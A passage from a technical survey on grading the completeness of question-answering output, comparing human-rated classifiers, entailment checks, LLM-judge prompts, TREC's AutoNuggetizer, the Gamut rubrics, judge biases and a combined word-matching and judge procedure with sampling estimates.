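A classifier can instead learn from human ratings. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* collected 23,260 ratings of model answers to SQuAD questions. Raters saw the question, passage, reference and model answer, and accepted the answer if it had at least the relevant information in the reference and added nothing misleading or excessive. Each rating therefore partly tests completeness. The definition is asymmetric, so an answer can improve on the reference and still pass.

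Raters accepted 55% of the pairs that were not exact matches, and two ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time. The paper then trained a BERT model, called BEM, to predict the verdicts. These are some of its examples, with token recall added:

| Question | Reference | Answer | Token recall | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Tesla graduate? | no | He never graduated from the university | 0/1 | Yes |
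| Which teachers are retiring most? | secondary school teachers | secondary school | 2/3 | Yes |
| What else is typical of the weather in Southern California? | infrequent rain | rain | 1/2 | No |
| How are NP and co-NP believed to relate? | NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 5/6 | No |

The last answer is wrong but has the highest recall. The question about teachers also shows why a classifier must be given the question, which already contains the missing word.

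Classifiers of this kind can mistake a related answer for an equivalent one. *CFMatch* examines the 16.2% of examples on which its improved classifiers disagreed with people. In two of these, the classifiers treated "Vietnam War" as equivalent to "Colonel Charlie Beckwith" and "English professional footballer" as equivalent to "England international player". The paper attributes the second mistake to high word overlap, but the two phrases share no words, so closeness in meaning is the more likely cause.

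A single yes-or-no verdict is also of little use for a long answer. An answer with four of the five required facts gets the same verdict as an answer with none, and the verdict doesn't show which fact is missing.

### Entailment checks on single facts

A text entails a statement if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the statement. "The patient received one gram of ceftriaxone" entails "the patient received an antibiotic", but the second doesn't entail the first. To test completeness, the grader splits the reference into facts and checks whether the answer entails each one. The score counts facts instead of words, so a fact that takes up one in ten of the reference's words isn't limited to a tenth of the score, as it is in token-overlap recall.

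Smaller models trained for entailment can judge whether an answer covers a fact, but recent work tends to use a general language model. Jafari and colleagues ask the model to imagine a careful reader who has only the answer's statements. The fact is covered if that reader would be confident that it is true. Outside knowledge doesn't count, and the model has to list the statements that support its verdict. On the boiling-water question, Answer C covers the lower boiling point but not the cause, even though a reader who knows physics could supply it.

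### A prompt that counts covered points

An LLM judge can also do the whole job in one step. The completeness prompt in *WinSyn*, from September 2026, gives the judge the question, the reference and the answer. In paraphrase, its instructions are:

1. List each distinct point of information in the reference.
2. Check whether the answer contains each point, and count a paraphrase as covered.
3. Take off marks in proportion to the points that are missing.
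4. Don't take off marks for correct additions, and ignore style and formatting.
5. Return the full list of points, the covered ones, the missing ones, a score and a brief reason.

The score is the number of covered points divided by the total, which is fact recall.

With this prompt, the judge splits the reference into points each time it grades an answer, so it may divide the same reference into six points for one system and eight for another. An easy fix is to split each reference once, have a person check the list, and reuse it. A program can then compute the score from the verdicts instead of the judge.

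*WinSyn* used this prompt on two systems, ReAct and Onyx, that answered questions about a simulated company's email. Completeness ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 across four sets of 22 to 28 questions. A separate prompt graded soundness, the absence of false statements. On the questions about a billing project, Onyx was slightly sounder than ReAct (0.81 to 0.78) but much less complete (0.43 to 0.61), a difference that a single grade for quality would have hidden. GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the model behind the two systems, so any preference for its own writing would raise both sets of scores.

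### Three ways to find an omission

Dejl and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the Findings of the ACL conference in July 2026, compared three methods for finding what an answer leaves out of a set of source texts:

- The entailment method splits the sources and the answer into single statements, discards irrelevant ones, and looks for source statements that nothing in the answer entails.
- The question-based method writes questions about the texts, answers them once from the sources and once from the answer, and compares the results. For Answer C, "Why does water boil at a lower temperature at high altitude?" would get a reply from the reference and none from the answer.
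- The end-to-end method gives a model the user's question, the sources and the answer, and asks for the covered and missing facts directly.

The researchers ran each method with five open-weight models on two datasets. WikiContradict supplied 1,200 answers based on pairs of contradictory Wikipedia passages, with human labels for whether each answer reflected neither passage, one or both. ConflictBank supplied 500 questions, each with a true statement and a false one as the "answers". The sources included texts supporting each statement. Because the labels don't list every missing fact, the researchers measured how often a method's scores were consistent with the labels.

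The end-to-end method had the best match rate, 0.85 with Llama 4. The question-based method reached 0.81 with gpt-oss-20b. The entailment method did worse than both. It checks statements in isolation and can lose the context that gives them meaning.

The end-to-end method depended more on the choice of model. Its average match rate had a standard deviation of 0.044 across the five models, compared with 0.009 for the question-based method. Comparing each method's best result out of five favours the method whose results vary more, so the lead of 0.85 over 0.81 is weaker evidence than it looks. The test also covers an unusual kind of omission, because an answer to a ConflictBank question is fully comprehensive only if it reports the false claim as well as the true one, which users often don't need.

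The entailment method also takes the most work. With *r* statements in the answer and *k* in the sources, it has to check

$$2rk+k(k-1)$$

relations. For 20 statements in the answer and 60 in the sources, that is 5,940. The question-based method compares only answers to the same question, and the end-to-end method makes no such comparisons.

Dejl and colleagues then scored models on 500 questions from Reddit, each with three source texts. Both of the better methods ranked gpt-oss-120b first and Qwen 2.5 72B last. But gpt-oss-120b scored 0.71 with the question-based method and 0.83 with the end-to-end method. This 0.12 difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst models under either method, so a completeness score is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

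### AutoNuggetizer at TREC 2024

Twenty-one years after its first nugget evaluation, TREC tested whether a language model could take over the assessors' work. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe the program, AutoNuggetizer. It prompts GPT-4o to do three things:

1. Read documents relevant to the question and build up a list of at most 30 nuggets, each of 1 to 12 words.
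2. Label each nugget vital or okay. The program keeps the top 20.
3. Read an answer and mark each nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported, at most ten at a time.

The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports.

One question asks how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, print a full answer to it. Here are five of the program's nuggets, with the share of each nugget's words that occur in that answer (articles dropped, no stemming):

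| Nugget | Word overlap | GPT-4o's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | 6/8 | Supported |
| African rulers waged wars to capture more slaves | 5/8 | Not supported |
| African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms | 5/6 | Partly supported |
| African rulers' involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | 6/8 | Supported |
| African rulers' trade led to increased internal slavery | 6/8 | Partly supported |

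Word overlap barely separates these nuggets, because they share most of their words with the question and with one another. GPT-4o's verdicts separate them well, but its verdict on firearms looks too strict, because the answer mentions guns among the rulers' rewards and later describes captives being exchanged for goods that included weapons.

#### Good rankings, weaker verdicts on single questions

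The test used questions from Bing's search logs that call for a long answer, and answers could be up to 400 words long. Assessors judged 45 runs on 56 questions. For 36 of the questions, they edited nuggets that GPT-4o had drafted, and for the other 20 they wrote their own. They then marked the answers without seeing the model's verdicts.

On the main score, the fully automatic ranking of runs had a Kendall's tau of 0.887 with the ranking based on edited nuggets and 0.727 with the one based on the assessors' own nuggets. Part of the difference arises because the second comparison used fewer questions. When the first comparison was limited to 20 questions, its tau fell to 0.826.

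Agreement was much weaker below the level of whole runs. When Pradeep and colleagues ranked the runs on one question at a time, tau averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, depending on the nuggets and the score. When they pooled every run's answers to every question into one ranking, tau was 0.30 to 0.44.

The 45 runs form 990 pairs. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.887 means the program put about 56 pairs in the wrong order. On single questions with edited nuggets, the average tau was 0.49, which means about 250 pairs in the wrong order per question. The program is therefore useful for choosing between systems but a poor guide to why one answer failed, as the paper acknowledges.

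Some of the weakness is unavoidable because an average question had about nine vital nuggets, so a single verdict changes an answer's score by about 0.11, enough to move it past several others. Much of the rest comes from the list of nuggets. When GPT-4o only marked the answers, using the assessors' edited nuggets, the average tau on single questions rose from 0.49 to 0.66 and the pooled tau from 0.33 to 0.60. Deciding which facts a good answer needs seems at least as hard for the model as recognizing them in an answer.

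The strong ranking doesn't by itself show that comparing meaning works better than matching words. POURPRE, which only counted shared words, reached 0.886 in 2003. Its task was easier, though, because people wrote its nuggets and most of the systems it graded copied sentences from the newspapers.

GPT-4o is far behind current models, and a newer judge may agree better with assessors on single questions. Keeping people in charge of the nugget list takes time. Assessors spent about an hour per question when they edited drafts and about two and a half hours when they wrote the nuggets themselves. Writing the lists by hand for all 301 questions in the contest would take around 750 hours.

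### Which facts count, and how much

A grader can also give more weight to the important facts on its list. Jafari and colleagues tested their importance weights on six models from 2024 and 2025. Their prompts were 183 requests for biographies, 200 questions from LongFact (which covers 38 topics) and 200 prompts from LongForm (a mixed set of writing tasks). For each prompt, a program retrieved documents, a language model extracted facts from them and rated their importance, and a judge checked which facts the answer covered.

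Recall was 3% to 11% on the biographies, 30% to 44% on LongFact and 4% to 9% on LongForm when every fact counted equally. The models did better when the list contained only the few most important facts, because they tended to include those and leave out much of the rest. An unweighted score would count the omission of a minor fact as heavily as the omission of a central one.

The paper also concludes that models do much better on precision than on recall. That holds for the biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Precision on the biographies was only 6% to 14%, probably in part because the retrieved documents did not cover many of the models' claims. These gaps also affect recall, because a fact that the search misses never enters the list.

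#### Gamut

Gamut goes further in describing what a complete answer looks like. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) built it from 1,813 questions about photographs, most taken with smart glasses. For example, someone looking at a flaky pastry might ask how bakers make the layers. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the questions and grading rubrics using web searches, and people revised them over several rounds.

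Each rubric starts as a structured description of a good answer. The description can contain single facts, lists where every item is required, lists where any few items are enough, steps in a fixed order, and relationships. Fixed rules then turn the description into yes-or-no checks, about 15 per question, in three tiers: critical, valuable and context.

Lists from which an answer needs only a few items address the problem of questions with many good answers, which no list of required facts can solve. About 86% of the questions have such a list. If seven dishes would be good examples, one critical check might require at least two of them, and seven valuable checks would give extra credit for each dish. These lists partly repair premise 1 for questions with many good answers, although a valid dish outside the list neither gains nor loses credit.

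A judge marks each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. If *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* are the numbers of each, the score for a tier is

$$s=\frac{M+0.5P-2C}{M+P+S+2C}$$

Suppose an answer meets three of six checks, partly meets one, misses one and contradicts one. It scores 1.5/7, or 0.21. If it had left out the false statement, it would have scored 3.5/6, or 0.58. The final score is 0.6 times the critical tier's score, plus 0.3 times the valuable tier's, plus 0.1 times the context tier's, so an answer with all the critical content and nothing else gets 0.6.

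Of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 58.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53.1% and GPT-5.4 42.6%. Gemini's answers missed 29% of the checks and contradicted 4%, so omissions were about seven times as common as contradictions. Gemini omitted some details because it failed to recognize the object in the photograph. When the question named the object, its score rose to 73.7%.

Gemini models took first, second and fourth place. They may be better at these questions, but Gemini also drafted the rubrics, which could favour facts that it tends to mention. Changing the judge would not reveal such a bias, because every judge uses the same rubrics.

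### Where LLM judges go wrong

Chen and colleagues did change the judge, and graded all 14 models again with Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3-VL 235B. Claude produced the same ranking as Gemini, and no score differed by more than 1.8 points. Qwen was more lenient:

| Model graded | Claude as judge | Gemini as judge | Qwen as judge | Qwen's score minus Gemini's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 58.7 | 67.0 | 8.3 |
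| GPT-4o | 33.6 | 34.2 | 38.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 31.2 | 33.0 | 44.0 | 11.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.7 | 18.3 | 22.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 12.6 | 13.7 | 23.0 | 9.3 |

Qwen's own answers gained 11 points, more than any other model's, and overtook GPT-4o's. The smaller Qwen model gained 9.3 points and overtook two Llama models. Qwen's results don't fit the paper's statements that no judge favours its own answers and that only neighbours in the ranking changed places.

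Self-preference is one possible explanation, but a judge that overlooked contradictions could also produce this result. According to Gemini, the two Qwen models contradicted their rubrics more often than any of the other models did, so overlooking contradictions would raise their scores the most, regardless of who wrote the answers.

The wording of the verdicts also matters. On the edited nuggets at TREC, assessors marked 35.6% as supported and 6.6% as partly supported, while GPT-4o marked 27.2% and 18.7%. Under the strict score, where partial support earns nothing, GPT-4o's score was 8.4 points lower than the assessors'. If partial support earned half a mark, the gap would shrink to about 2.4 points. The assessors agreed with nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's "supported" verdicts, but GPT-4o marked as supported only about two thirds of the nuggets that they did.

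Long answers have an advantage here too. Under a prompt like *WinSyn*'s, adding correct facts can only help. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and covered 44.4% of the facts. GPT-4o-mini covered 42.6% with about 38 claims, and a larger share of its claims had support. Recall alone makes the two look about equally good. LLM judges can also prefer longer answers for no good reason, a bias that *The illusion of a perfect metric* finds in several studies. AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to compare answers, added a length correction because of this bias.

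Language-model judges can be less accurate when they check long lists. In the LongRecall tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse than simple name matching when it had to check all the facts in one prompt. AutoNuggetizer reduces this risk by limiting each prompt to ten nuggets. But shorter lists require more calls, and a benchmark can need many verdicts. Gamut needs about 27,500 for each model it tests.

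#### How much structure a judge needs

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research institute RAND, that building a more elaborate grader to avoid these faults usually isn't worthwhile. They tested five designs with five language models on four benchmarks that experts had graded. The simplest design, a single prompt with the whole rubric, reduced the average distance from the experts' scores the most, by 9 to 25 percentage points.

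Splitting the rubric into separate criteria, having a model write the grading prompt, and tuning the prompt automatically with DSPy all did worse than a single prompt. These methods often added noise or fitted the practice data too closely. Giving the judge a list of items had no consistent advantage, though it may help small models or tasks with many criteria. In several cases, the single prompt was at least as accurate as people without expert knowledge, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

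This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who consider judges far more reliable on simple yes-or-no checks. But the two designs have different purposes. RAND measured how close a judge's overall score came to an expert's, and mistakes about single facts can cancel out in an overall score. Someone who wants to know what an answer left out needs each verdict to be right. The end-to-end method did well in the work of Dejl and colleagues, which suggests that a single prompt returning a list of covered and missing facts is a sensible compromise.

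### A combined procedure

Since word matching costs almost nothing and judges are better with paraphrases, a grader can use both. The procedure has four steps.

If the cleaned-up answer is identical to the reference, the grader marks it correct, even if it repeats a mistake or omission in the reference.

A grader can sort the remaining answers by token recall, accepting those with full recall, rejecting those with none, and sending the uncertain ones in between to a judge. In Qaviar's data from 1999, which cover short answers, 5,027 of 37,927 answers had full recall and 30,045 had none, leaving 2,855 (7.5%) for the judge. If the judge made no mistakes, this procedure would agree with the assessors on 97.7% of all answers, compared with 95.2% for the best recall pass mark alone. If the judge got one answer in ten wrong, agreement would still be 96.9%.

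The right limits depend on the type of question. *PEDANTS* (2024), a classifier that needs little computing power, learns how much overlap to require for different types, such as questions that begin with "who". The boiling-water answers showed that no limit is safe for explanations, so the judge should grade all of them.

Some short answers with full recall should be checked again. A program can send an answer to the judge if it contains a number or a "not" that the reference lacks, or if it is several times as long as the reference. This would catch "Antibiotics do not treat bacterial infections" and most lists of guesses, but not swapped roles, such as an answer that reverses a flight's origin and destination.

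A language-model judge can grade the answers that token recall leaves uncertain. It receives the question, the answer and a fixed list of facts, and points to the words that support each verdict. Using a judge from a different model family than the system under test removes one source of bias. The judge can still be too strict about partial matches or mistake a related fact for the right one, and it does not check the answers that token recall has already accepted or rejected.

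People should grade a random sample from every group, including the high scorers. In the Qaviar example with a perfect judge, 884 mistakes remain: 336 correct answers with no matching words and 548 wrong answers with full recall. People who checked only low scorers would miss 62% of these mistakes.

A plain random sample is inefficient. Among 100 answers drawn from the whole set, only about 13 would have full recall, and one or two of those would be wrong. Among 100 drawn from the full-recall group, about 11 would be wrong. It is better to sample each group separately and then weight the results by group size. If group *k* has *N*<sub>k</sub> of the *N* answers and people find an error rate of *e*<sub>k</sub> in its sample, the estimated error rate for the whole procedure is

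$$E=\sum_k\frac{N_k}{N}\,e_k$$

The graders should work from the question as well as the reference, or they will repeat the reference's omissions. They can also miss rare mistakes. If 3% of a group's verdicts are wrong, a sample of 100 has about a 5% chance of containing no mistakes (0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.05). In a group of 5,027 answers, that would leave about 150 mistakes undetected.
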